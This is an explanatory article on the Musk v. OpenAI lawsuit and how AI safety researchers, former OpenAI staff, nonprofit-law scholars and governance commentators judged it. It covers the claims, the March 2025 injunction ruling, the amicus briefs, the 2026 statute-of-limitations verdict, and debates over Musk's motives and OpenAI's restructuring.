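# How the AI safety and governance community received Musk v. OpenAI

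## The lawsuit, its outcome and the people who judged it

Musk v. OpenAI, officially captioned Musk v. Altman, is a federal lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, of abandoning the charitable purpose for which he had given it money. Musk co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and left its board in 2018. He sued the company, its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and later its biggest investor, Microsoft. The main claims went to trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk lost because he had sued too late. The court never decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed a charity, the question that drew AI safety researchers, former OpenAI staff and scholars of nonprofit law to the case.

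### How OpenAI's structure changed

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose stated purpose was to build AI safely and for everyone's benefit. In 2019, the year after Musk left the board, its leaders created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing and staff, and capped the returns investors could earn. Microsoft invested $13 billion between 2019 and 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

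In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of its for-profit subsidiary (the 2024 plan), but it dropped the proposal in May 2025. A different deal, the 2025 restructuring, closed on 28 October 2025, after the attorneys general of California and Delaware approved it. An attorney general is a state's chief legal officer and supervises charities on the public's behalf. The deal turned the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public benefit alongside shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of the new company and Microsoft received 27 percent. Employees and other investors held the rest.

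The Foundation still formally controls the company, but Musk's lawyers called that control nominal. They told the jury that the Foundation had hired its first employees only a month before the trial, and that it mostly made grants and did little AI research.

### From 26 claims to two

Musk first sued in California state court in San Francisco on 29 February 2024, alleging that OpenAI had broken its founding agreement. He withdrew that suit and on 5 August 2024 filed a much broader one in federal court, where the case went to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. The new suit alleged racketeering and fraud, and in November he added Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of making anticompetitive deals with OpenAI, as Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* recounts. OpenAI (2026) counted 26 claims in all in a later court filing.

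Most of Musk's claims never reached trial. In November 2024 he asked for a preliminary injunction, a court order that would have blocked OpenAI's conversion until the trial was over. The judge refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial on the core claims. The next month she put the antitrust claims on hold indefinitely, according to *OpenAI And Musk Get 2026 Trial Date, Likely Sans Microsoft* (Atkins, 2025). She also dismissed three derivative claims, in which Musk had sued to recover money for the nonprofit, because he lacked standing, the legal right to bring them. In August 2025 she dismissed the racketeering claims. The same order let OpenAI pursue a countersuit over what it called harassment and a "sham" offer by Musk to buy the company, according to *Judge lets OpenAI countersue Musk over 'sham' bid, harassment* (Daily Journal, 2025).

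Outside observers cared most about the claim of breach of charitable trust. A charitable trust is a legal duty to use donated assets only for a stated charitable purpose. OpenAI (2025) asked the judge to reject the claim without a trial, arguing that no such trust existed and that Musk lacked standing to enforce one. She declined in January 2026, ruling only that the question of whether a trust existed deserved a trial. She wrote that the evidence was unclear but that Musk claimed to have attached two conditions to his gifts, that OpenAI be open source and that it stay a nonprofit (quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*).

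Musk dropped his remaining fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before jury selection, leaving two claims against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. To prove breach of charitable trust, he had to show that his dealings with the founders had created a trust and that the later restructurings violated it. To prove unjust enrichment, he had to show that Altman and Brockman had made profits the law would not let them keep. Brockman disclosed at trial that his stake was worth about $30 billion. The only claim left against Microsoft was for aiding and abetting the breach of trust, so it depended on the breach claim.

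Accounts differ on how much Musk gave OpenAI. His lawyers used a figure of $38 million at trial, and most reports of the verdict repeat it. Coverage of his injunction request in late 2024 put his contributions between 2016 and 2020 at $44 million. Fortune (2025) reported about $45 million and attributed the figure to his lawyer. Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al*, a running record of the case, used $45 million until early January 2026 and $38 million from the middle of that month, when the judge sent the case to trial.

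### The lawyers

Marc Toberoff, a lawyer best known for winning back film and comic-book rights for writers and their heirs, ran the case in its early stages. Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*, from March 2025, lists two lawyers for Musk, both from Toberoff's firm, Toberoff & Associates. At the injunction hearing in February 2025, the judge asked why anyone would put tens of millions of dollars into OpenAI without a written contract. Toberoff replied that the relationship between Musk and Altman had been "built on trust".

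Steven Molo, of the firm MoloLamken, led Musk's case at trial. He gave the opening statement, questioned Brockman about a journal from the company's early days and made a closing argument. WIRED, in a story reposted as askhoma's *Elon Musk Loses Landmark Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, called Molo "lead trial attorney" and Toberoff one of Musk's other attorneys. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* calls Toberoff the lead attorney, but WIRED's description fits Molo's role in court better. Toberoff stayed on the team and spoke for Musk to the press. During the trial, the judge rebuked him over testimony about Musk's bid for OpenAI because she considered the testimony a waste of time.

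### What Musk asked for

Musk changed the remedies he sought three weeks before the trial, and the change matters for how people judged his motives. In January 2026 his lawyers had asked for disgorgement, the surrender of wrongful gains. According to OpenAI, this would have required its nonprofit to pay Musk himself more than $100 billion, even though he had brought the suit in the charity's name. His damages expert, Paul Wazzan, multiplied the current value of the for-profit business by the nonprofit's share, then by the portion of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk's contributions.

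On 7 April Musk amended his request so that any money would go to the nonprofit. He also asked the court to remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, remove Altman and Brockman as officers, undo the 2025 restructuring, and issue a continuing order holding OpenAI to its original commitments. Toberoff told the *Wall Street Journal* that Musk "is not seeking a single dollar for himself" and that this had been the essence of the complaint from the start.

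OpenAI's lawyers called the amendment a "legal ambush". They objected to its timing and also argued that Musk had no right to request what it sought. They said that a claim to recover money for the nonprofit is a derivative claim, which the judge had already ruled Musk could not bring. They added that California law lets only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general seek a director's removal, and that Musk was none of these. They also noted that Musk's own expert on nonprofits, David Schizer, had testified that he was concerned about "earlier" restructurings, not the 2025 one.

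Reports put the final demand at up to $134 billion or at $150 billion. No court ever ruled on it.

### The trial and the verdict

Lawyers picked the jury on 27 April, and Musk testified over the next three days. Musk's lawyer, Molo, told the jurors in his opening, "The case isn't about Mr. Musk, it's about the defendants," the public radio station WYSU (2026) reported. Musk's side compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over the building and sold the Picassos. OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy said in closing that no testimony or document showed any restriction on Musk's donations, and that Musk had joined discussions about a for-profit arm before he left OpenAI.

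Parts of the trial dealt directly with AI safety and governance. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former OpenAI board members, spoke about the board's decision to fire Altman in 2023, which OpenAI reversed within days. But the judge excluded the wider argument about AI. When Molo asked what Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher and witness for Musk's side, could discuss on the stand, she replied that existential risk (the danger that AI could destroy humanity) was outside the scope of the trial.

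The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge. In March she had ordered the jurors to consider whether Musk had met the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for bringing a claim, and this was the only question they answered. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had missed the deadline. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding as the court's own the same day and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. The fullest account is Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).

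The cut-off date for each claim was counted back from the day Musk brought it. The American Bazaar lists the dates as 5 August 2021 for breach of charitable trust, three years before the federal suit; 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment; and 14 November 2021 for the claim against Microsoft, which Musk added later. Musk's lawyers argued that the breach was not complete, or at least that he did not know of it, until 2023, when a $10 billion Microsoft investment led OpenAI to remove the cap on profits. OpenAI's lawyers argued that the time limit had started running much earlier, since Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and the for-profit arm dated from 2019. The judge had twice refused to decide this herself because it was a dispute of fact.

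William Savitt, who led OpenAI's trial team, told reporters afterward, "It's not a technical decision, it's a substantive one." He said the jury had found that Musk held back his claims to use them against a competitor. Musk's lawyer, Molo, called the deadline a "technical" defense and stressed that there was "no finding on breach of charitable trust".

Molo is right about what the jury left open. Savitt also has a point, because the jurors could find that Musk sued too late only by rejecting his account of when the wrong happened or when he learned of it. But that finding doesn't establish why he waited, so Savitt's remark about a weapon goes beyond the verdict. Musk's claim, in a post on X, that the only open question is when Altman and Brockman stole the charity also goes beyond it.

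### The appeal and the claims still open

Musk announced on X that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. Toberoff gave reporters a one-word statement, "appeal" (The Ringer, 2026). Headlines reporting that Musk is already appealing are based on these announcements. It is unconfirmed whether he has filed, or what the status of an appeal would be in December 2026.

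Musk would face a hard task on appeal. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reported that the judge suggested this on the day of the verdict, because whether he had missed the deadline was a question of fact and "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the jury. Appeals courts are much more willing to correct errors of law than to reweigh evidence.

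The antitrust claims that the judge had put on hold and OpenAI's countersuit remained unresolved after May. On 1 July she appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims, any counterclaims and everything else that had not reached final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). Later that month, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could get the antitrust claims a hearing, though they doubted that the claims would get far. The claims concern competition between AI companies and have little to do with OpenAI's charitable mission.

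### Who judged the case

Many AI safety researchers, who study how to keep advanced AI from causing serious harm, had treated a nonprofit's control of OpenAI as a safeguard. Some former employees had joined the company partly because of it. In April 2025, twelve of them, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, asked to file an amicus brief, a written argument from someone who is not a party to the case.

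Scholars of nonprofit law were more interested in whether a donor, or only an attorney general, may enforce a charity's promises. AI governance commentators and the campaigners who lobbied the attorneys general often cared less about Musk's claims than about what would happen to the nonprofit's power and money.

The evidence for these views is what named people published, signed, or told a court or a reporter. It shows which arguments they made, but not how widely their colleagues agreed. During the trial, Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* wrote that "most legal analysts" thought Musk's case weak, but that is a journalist's impression of lawyers' views on who would win. Someone could expect Musk to lose and still think he had raised the right question.

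## The view that the suit raised a real question about OpenAI's mission

Two groups argued this view in amicus briefs to the court. Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns on AI policy, filed one in December 2024, and the twelve former OpenAI employees filed theirs in April 2025. Both opposed the 2024 plan because it would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business.

### Why the two groups wanted nonprofit control

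Encode filed its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024) on 27 December, a day after OpenAI published its restructuring plan. Encode supported only the part of Musk's injunction request that would have stopped the restructuring, and did not address his antitrust claims. Musk's side consented to the filing, but OpenAI and Microsoft did not. In a press release, Encode (2024) announced support from leading AI researchers, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton.

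Encode's main legal argument concerned directors' duties. In Delaware, whose law governs OpenAI's nonprofit, the directors of a charitable corporation have a special duty to advance its charitable goals, but the directors of a public benefit corporation owe no legal duty to the people it is supposed to benefit. Encode concluded that the plan would replace a board that had to put the mission first with one that had to weigh it against profit.

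Encode gave two examples of what the public would lose. The first was a promise in OpenAI's charter, a statement of principles on its website. If another safety-conscious project comes close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can outperform humans) before OpenAI does, OpenAI promises to stop competing with that project and start helping it. Encode asked how a company that must seek a return for investors could legally do that for a competitor. The second was the nonprofit board's power to cancel equity. Altman wrote in an October 2022 text message that the capped-profit structure "lets the board cancel all equity if needed for safety", which the board could not do after handing over control.

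Encode also argued that control over AGI was a charitable asset that the nonprofit should not sell at any price. It reasoned that no payment could make up for the loss of control, because Altman had said that AGI would get built "exactly once" and OpenAI had warned investors that money might not mean much afterward. This argument is weaker than the one about directors' duties because it depends on OpenAI's forecasts being right.

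The former employees had seen the company from the inside, and most had worked in AI safety or policy, according to Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, Steven Adler and Richard Ngo. They said that nonprofit control had been a critical condition of their involvement and that OpenAI had used it to recruit people who worried about safety. Some had turned down offers from Google and Anthropic because of nonprofit control, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them*. The former employees wrote that shareholders in control of the company would want it to "race ahead to catch up, potentially cutting corners on safety". In a passage quoted by NBC San Diego, they wrote that the nonprofit would "fundamentally violate its mission" if it agreed to give up its controlling role.

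One of the twelve, Todor Markov, attached a personal declaration. He wrote that Altman had lied to employees about agreements that stopped departing staff from ever criticizing the company, and he called the charter a "smoke screen" that provided "no real check" on OpenAI's growth. Markov had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor, but he told Goldman that a large fraction of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so a win for Musk could have cost him a lot of money.

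Markov's declaration is somewhat at odds with the brief, because if the charter never restrained OpenAI, it is less clear what the public would lose when the nonprofit gave up control. The best answer is probably that the nonprofit's legal power had value even if nobody was using it well, because a later board or a court could still use it.

Gonzalez Rogers accepted Encode's brief but turned down the former employees' in a footnote to her ruling on OpenAI's motions to dismiss, which Midpage's *Musk v. Altman* (2025) dates to 1 May. She wrote that their brief made factual assertions and "does not assist the Court's understanding of the legal issues" then before her. Timing probably hurt the former employees. Encode had written while the judge was considering an injunction, when she had to weigh the public interest, but by April she was deciding which of Musk's claims were legally adequate.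 Her refusal doesn't show whether she believed the former employees. Accepting Encode's brief also had little visible effect, since her March order doesn't cite it or discuss AI safety.

### What the judge decided in March 2025

The judge set out the test for an injunction in her *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. A plaintiff must show four things:

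- he is likely to win the case;
- he is likely to suffer irreparable harm if the court waits;
- the balance of fairness between the two sides favors him;
- an injunction would serve the public interest.

Federal courts in California apply these factors on a sliding scale, so a strong showing on one can make up for a weaker showing on another. But the plaintiff always has to raise at least a serious question about the merits.

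Musk, his AI company xAI and the former OpenAI board member Shivon Zilis asked for four injunctions. Three concerned competition or self-dealing, and all three failed, two of them for lack of standing. The fourth, which would have stopped OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit, came closest to being granted.

Musk had no contract or gift agreement that set terms for his donations, so he relied on emails. In September 2017, annoyed by talk of a for-profit company, he told his co-founders that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made "a firm commitment to stay" a nonprofit. Altman replied, "I remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" In response to the suit, OpenAI presented evidence that Musk himself had thought about turning OpenAI into a for-profit. Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's position that there was no evidence its founders had solicited his money on these terms. She found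 the emails "highly suggestive" but not enough for an injunction, and called Musk's likelihood of success "a toss-up".

She wrote that the other three factors were "derivative of, and dependent on, the first". If Musk's gifts had created a trust, preventing a breach would be in the public interest. She pointed to OpenAI's certificates of incorporation, which state that it was "not organized for the private gain of any person" and that its technology would benefit the public. Fairness would also "certainly tip" toward Musk if there was a trust and it was breached.

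She left the condition out in two places. She wrote that Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. She also agreed that it causes "significant and irreparable harm" to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit with the public's money, by which she meant donations that had earned donors a tax deduction. But she noted that Musk's recent $97.4 billion offer for OpenAI's assets undermined his claim of irreparable harm.

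The judge offered to hold an early trial that fall because of the public interest at stake. She thought the full case would probably not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

### The dispute over the order

Joseph Grundfest, an emeritus professor at Stanford Law School, disagreed with most headlines, which reported a defeat for Musk. In NBC Bay Area's *Musk loses injunction bid in OpenAI lawsuit but still wins big* (2025), he took the judge to mean "that there might well be a charitable trust" and a serious flaw in OpenAI's plan, but that she needed more evidence.

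Michael Dorff, who heads a business law institute at UCLA, called the order "a big win for Musk" because a pending trial would make it hard for OpenAI to move quickly. Dorff also thought OpenAI had a weak case on the merits, because a nonprofit is only supposed to change its purpose when the old one is obsolete. The March of Dimes, for example, took up other causes after polio had almost disappeared, but OpenAI's purpose of developing AI safely for everyone's benefit is not obsolete.

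Garrison Lovely, a freelance journalist who covers AI, wrote that the judge had essentially said the injunction would be justified if Musk clearly had standing. In *Emergency pod*, recorded two days after the order for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, podcast host Rob Wiblin took the "toss-up" to be about whether Musk could bring the case at all, and said the judge seemed "very sympathetic to Musk" on the substance. A former OpenAI employee, whom Lovely did not name, put Musk's chance of winning on the merits at "definitely over 75%" if he had standing.

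A pseudonymous blogger, who was skeptical of OpenAI and was not a lawyer, replied that this was a misreading. In the blogger's view, the toss-up was about whether the early emails had created a trust. Without a trust, there could be no breach for the judge to object to. The blogger added that the judge had discussed the public interest because the test for an injunction required it, and that nearly everything she wrote about it was conditional. The blogger also thought that people in AI safety were too confident about the case and too hopeful that lawsuits could change what AI companies do.

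The text of the order mostly supports the blogger. In footnote 11, Gonzalez Rogers rejected OpenAI's separate argument that Musk lacked standing. "For purposes of this motion", she found his standing sufficient as a settlor, the person who puts property into a trust. Older legal authorities generally did not let settlors enforce charitable trusts, but she followed a "modern trend" toward allowing it. Musk therefore had standing and still did not get his injunction, which is hard to reconcile with what Lovely and Wiblin wrote. The 75 percent estimate has the same problem, because the judge had accepted Musk's standing when she called the merits a toss-up. Bloomberg reported that she upheld his standing again in January 2026, when OpenAI argued that he had lost it by donating through an intermediary.

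Still, the two questions are more closely related than the blogger allowed. The judge had given Musk standing as a settlor, meaning someone who creates a trust. A finding that his gifts created no trust would therefore have both defeated his claim and removed his basis for standing. Commentators understandably confused the two questions.

Wiblin also raised the idea that the judge had written the order to prompt the attorneys general to act, and his guest, Rose Chan Loui, found this "very plausible". The evidence for it is thin. The District Court's order mentions California's attorney general as a party to the case and in the discussion of who may sue over self-dealing, but it contains no invitation to step in. The judge's offer of an early trial, which she didn't have to make, is better evidence that she was worried.

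Grundfest's reading, that the order was a real threat to OpenAI's plan but not a sign that Musk would win, holds up best. OpenAI dropped the 2024 plan two months later, but it was also in talks with the attorneys general by then, so it is hard to say how much the order contributed. The blogger had suggested that the attorneys general might settle their concerns with OpenAI out of court, which is roughly how the 2025 restructuring came about.

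### If Musk's gifts created no trust

Chan Loui, an expert on nonprofit law at UCLA, said on the podcast that "charitable trust" can mean two things in this case. Musk's claim depended on a particular understanding between him and OpenAI's founders. But California also treats a charity's assets in general as held in charitable trust, which is why OpenAI had to register with the state. Chan Loui said there was "really no question" that OpenAI had assets held in this second kind of trust. The trust came from "OpenAI's commitment to the public", whatever Musk expected when he donated, so his emails mattered only to whether he was the right person to sue.

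If the jury had reached the question and found that Musk's gifts created no trust, Musk would have lost, but the nonprofit would still have had to follow its certificate of incorporation, and its directors would still have owed the duty that Encode described. The finding would not have made any of OpenAI's restructurings lawful; somebody else, most obviously an attorney general, would have had to challenge them. The blogger's point that there is no wrong without a trust therefore holds for Musk's claim but not for the public's.

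A win for Musk would not have settled the public's claim either. A court could have enforced his two conditions, which concerned open source and nonprofit status, without deciding whether the safety promises that Encode relied on were binding. Those promises come mostly from the charter, OpenAI's website and its filings with tax and state authorities. The passage that the judge quoted from the certificate of incorporation does not mention safety, and the certificate is looser than Musk's condition on open source, which it promises only "when applicable".

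### OpenAI's defense

OpenAI maintained that Musk's gifts came with no conditions, but the evidence was mixed. At a hearing in January 2026, the judge said there was "plenty of evidence" that OpenAI's leaders had given assurances about keeping the nonprofit structure, according to Reuters' *Musk lawsuit over OpenAI for-profit conversion can head to trial* (2026). Her ruling that month cited a private note that Brockman wrote in late 2017. In the note, as quoted by Bloomberg, he wrote "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" and added that if they became a "b-corp" (a company with a social purpose) three months later, "then it was a lie".

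The note is embarrassing but inconclusive, because a founder can assure a donor that he means to keep a structure without agreeing that the money may be used only under that structure. The jury would have had to decide which had happened, but it never reached that question.

OpenAI's other defense was that its structure served its mission. In its countersuit, OpenAI (2025) stated that its one mission since its founding had been to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. When the former employees filed their brief, the company told Goldman, "Our nonprofit isn't going anywhere, and our mission will remain the same." It added that Anthropic and xAI were public benefit corporations too. The company's response didn't answer the former employees, who worried that the nonprofit would lose control, not that it would disappear.

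Chan Loui gave a better version of the argument, as she understood it. OpenAI thinks that bad actors are also trying to build AGI and that the public will be better off if OpenAI gets there first. That takes enormous capital, which OpenAI believed it could raise only by ending the nonprofit's control. On this view, OpenAI would still be pursuing the same purpose by a different method.

This argument has some merit, because a nonprofit in charge of a company that has fallen far behind would have little influence over how others build AGI. But to accept it, the public must trust that OpenAI is the best company to win, and Chan Loui saw no reason why people should "necessarily agree" with that. The argument is also hard to reconcile with the charter, in which OpenAI worried about a competitive race and promised to help a safety-conscious rival that was ahead. Wiblin accepted that OpenAI needed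 capital but thought the nonprofit could offer investors better returns and still keep the power to slow things down.

The 2025 restructuring came closer to Wiblin's suggestion than the 2024 plan had, because the nonprofit kept formal control. On paper, that meets the main objection in both amicus briefs.

### Reactions to the verdict

Two law professors, Ian Murray of the University of Western Australia and Alexandra Andhov of the University of Auckland, doubted that formal control meant much. In *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost* (2026), they described the company as "a profit-seeking enterprise with a charitable shareholder". They pointed to the board's firing of Altman in 2023. Within five days, pressure from Microsoft and employees had brought him back and forced the board out. This is strong evidence that a board can have legal power it is unable to use. But it happened under the old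 structure, which Encode and the former employees wanted to keep, so it weakens their case as well as OpenAI's.

Murray and Andhov wrote that the verdict was "a statement about timing, not purpose". They expected any appeal to be decided on a narrow point, such as when a reasonable person in Musk's position should have realized that OpenAI had changed. That would leave it legally undecided whether OpenAI is a nonprofit for humanity or a corporation for its shareholders. They also thought the case showed how hard it is to rely on private individuals to enforce the rules that govern nonprofits.

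Ray Seilie, a trial lawyer, similarly said in Axios' *In Musk v. Altman trial, the entire AI industry lost* that the trial had ended with "a predictable whimper" and had left open how far a nonprofit may change its structure after making promises to donors and the public. If Chan Loui is right, this trial could have settled that question only for promises to donors.

Musk's side saw a danger to charities in general. Molo told the jurors that if they let OpenAI off, anyone could take over a nonprofit and use its assets to make money, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI verdict leaves bigger AI questions unresolved* (2026). After losing, Musk wrote on X that the verdict created "a precedent to loot charities". The verdict set no such precedent, because the jury decided that one donor had sued too late, and a donor or an attorney general who sues in time is no worse off.

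Other people who work on AI governance were less interested in the law. Raffi Krikorian, the chief technology officer of Mozilla, told Axios that a bigger choice was still to come, between AI as a public service and AI as products that customers cannot easily leave. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, an AI governance group, was blunter about the motives involved, including Musk's. "Does anybody really believe that love of humanity is driving any of this?" he asked. "It's power."

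## Doubts about Musk as the person bringing the case

Others besides Aguirre doubted Musk's motives. Musk had tried to take control of OpenAI before he left, and he owned a competitor by the time he sued, so even people who agreed with his complaint could wish that someone else had made it.

### The struggle for control in 2017 and 2018

FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the text of the judge's January ruling, describes in detail how the founders fell out. In 2017 they worried that donations would never cover the cost of building AGI. Altman, Brockman and a third co-founder, Ilya Sutskever, leaned toward adding a for-profit affiliate. Musk wanted to run whatever came next. Brockman testified that Musk had at first seemed open to having Altman as chief executive, but in the end "he said people needed to know he was in charge" (SecurityWeek, *Worries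 About AI's Risks to Humanity Loom Over the Trial*).

In February 2018, the month he left the board, Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow" to fund its research. His co-founders refused. Musk had insisted throughout these talks that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor", but his proposal would have made it dependent on him and on a company with shareholders.

In private notes from September 2017, Brockman asked himself whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. In the same entry, he asked what would "take me to $1B". The notes fit both OpenAI's story that the founders feared Musk's control and Musk's story that they wanted to get rich.

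OpenAI also argued that Musk had accepted its shift to a for-profit structure. Altman sent him draft terms for the new subsidiary in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019, and Musk answered neither. When the press reported the news a few days later, he asked Altman to "be explicit that I have no financial interest" in the subsidiary. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that Musk had never told him that Microsoft's investments broke any commitment.

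Musk answered that he had never opposed a for-profit arm, only one that ran the nonprofit. "The tail shouldn't wag the dog," he testified, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He said he had expected a limit on profits and expected the arm to close once OpenAI had worked out how to build AGI. The January ruling gives this some support. Altman had told Musk that investors "should never expect a profit", and the judge saw no evidence that Altman had told him either that the profit cap was more than $250 billion or that OpenAI had moved nearly all its intellectual property out of the nonprofit. So the emails show that Musk knew about a for-profit arm and put up with it, but not that he approved of what it became.

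### xAI

Musk founded xAI, the maker of the chatbot Grok, as a for-profit company in 2023, and it has since merged with his rocket company, SpaceX. OpenAI and Microsoft said his real aim in suing was to give xAI an advantage, Bloomberg reported. His lawyers tried to keep xAI's business out of the trial and mostly failed. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, the judge called his involvement in xAI "highly relevant" because his credibility and possible financial incentives were "directly at issue", but she ruled out a "mini-trial about xAI".

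Musk testified that the people building AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns", and later acknowledged that xAI is a for-profit, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI*. When OpenAI's lawyer, Savitt, asked what he knew about OpenAI's safety procedures, Musk replied that a company seeking profit couldn't be safe, which would mean that xAI can't be safe either.

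Savitt also asked Musk whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, meaning that it had trained Grok on their outputs. Musk called distillation a general practice among AI companies. Pressed on whether that meant yes, he said, "Partly." His own company had therefore gained from the commercial products he was condemning, though this doesn't bear on what OpenAI promised him in 2015.

xAI's safety record gave his critics more to work with. Grok had posted racist messages, made nonconsensual images of adults and generated explicit images of children, as Axios pointed out, adding that nobody had yet raised this at the trial. *Elon Musk's 7 biggest stumbles on the stand at OpenAI trial* also held two exchanges against him. Savitt confronted him with having called OpenAI's safety team "jackasses", and Musk did not recognize the term "safety card", an informal name for the document in which a developer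 reports a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. The second exchange is weak evidence, since xAI calls its own versions "model cards" and Musk may have tripped over the name. What Grok did is much harder to explain away.

Musk's record on openness is also mixed. He said he had donated to OpenAI on the condition that it be open source, yet his company xAI sued to block a California law that requires AI companies to disclose what is in their training data. Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that a district court denied xAI's request and that the state has asked the appeals court to uphold that decision. xAI separately sued OpenAI over trade secrets. A San Francisco judge dismissed that suit in June 2026 because xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced a former xAI engineer to steal the secrets, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge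 dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, Musk and a group of investors offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's stake in OpenAI's business. At the time, he was asking the court to stop the nonprofit from giving up control, so he was offering to buy something he said OpenAI had no right to sell. His side answered that the nonprofit would return to its original purpose under his offer.

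Chan Loui explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast why the bid mattered even if it failed. Under the 2024 plan, OpenAI meant to compensate the nonprofit for its interest in the company, and press reports had suggested a figure of $30 billion to $40 billion. Because the nonprofit's board had put that interest up for sale, it had to consider unsolicited offers. It could reject Musk's, but it would have to justify taking less from OpenAI, and the attorneys general would be checking. The bid therefore set "kind of a floor" for the price. Chan Loui said most people saw it as a tactic to push OpenAI toward $100 billion, so that any conversion would not be "on the cheap".

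She wasn't sure that $97.4 billion was enough. It was about 62 percent of OpenAI's $156 billion valuation from the previous autumn, but only about 37 percent of the $260 billion valuation at which the Japanese investor SoftBank was then considering an investment. She also thought that control of OpenAI was in some ways "priceless".

The board could refuse Musk's offer on the grounds that he might not have the money, that his ownership of xAI raised antitrust problems, or that it objected to the people he would appoint. Chan Loui expected him to want a majority of the nonprofit's board seats, which is the usual way to take over a nonprofit. But she and Wiblin noted that he could meet the objection to his appointees by nominating independent experts such as Hinton. Altman publicly rejected the offer almost at once. Chan Loui considered this a slip, because the decision belonged to the nonprofit's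 board.

The nonprofit never sold control, so nobody can say whether Musk's bid raised the price. Still, Chan Loui's argument shows how a self-interested bid could have helped the charity. The bid hurt Musk's case, because the judge counted it against him when she refused the injunction.

### Gary Marcus's view

In *Three thoughts on the Musk-OpenAI lawsuit*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote that he trusted neither side and had spoken publicly against both. Musk's company stood to gain if OpenAI lost, and Marcus found Musk's motives "suspect" even though Musk had promised any proceeds to the nonprofit.

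But Marcus went on to say that Musk "has a point". He argued that OpenAI had repeatedly promised, in legal documents and in public, to be a nonprofit for the benefit of humanity, and had "welched". He pointed to a 2017 video in which Altman said OpenAI was a nonprofit because "we don't ever want to be making decisions to benefit shareholders". In Marcus's view, OpenAI had used that promise to recruit staff, gain Musk's money and the use of his reputation, and get its tax exemption. He thought the world would be better off if the court undid the change and forced the company to benefit humanity.

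Judging from press reports, Marcus also thought Musk might be making the trial too much about himself, and he predicted that Musk would lose if it became a referendum on him. He hoped the lawyers would focus on OpenAI's pattern of behavior and say less about Musk's contributions.

Musk lost because the jurors found that he had sued too late. They gave no opinion of his character, but their decision did depend on what he knew. Marcus was right that a trial about Musk would go badly, though better behavior in court would not have made the lawsuit timely.

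### What the jury heard about AI safety

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was Musk's only expert witness on AI itself. He proposed to give four opinions:

- AI is a powerful and transformative technology;
- without more work on understanding and controlling it, AI carries substantial risks of misuse, malfunction and wider effects on society;
- companies and governments have very strong incentives to pursue AGI despite those risks;
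- the risks could become catastrophic if nobody deals with them adequately.

OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell. At a hearing in March 2026, its lawyer said Russell had put the risk of an existential disaster at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, which would add up to between 10 and 26 percent. The lawyer argued that the figure had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their families, Local News Matters reported. Musk's lawyers replied that they were only citing industry leaders' estimates to show that a risk existed.

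The judge allowed Russell's first three opinions. She held that they could help the jury decide whether OpenAI had broken its charitable commitments by pursuing profit, even though he had not studied OpenAI's own safety practices. She excluded the fourth because it relied on other people's estimates of the probability of human extinction, which Russell did not adopt as his own. In the same order, she excluded as hearsay a series of May 2024 posts in which a former OpenAI executive explained why he left, but allowed testimony about an article on AI regulation by the former board members Toner and McCauley.

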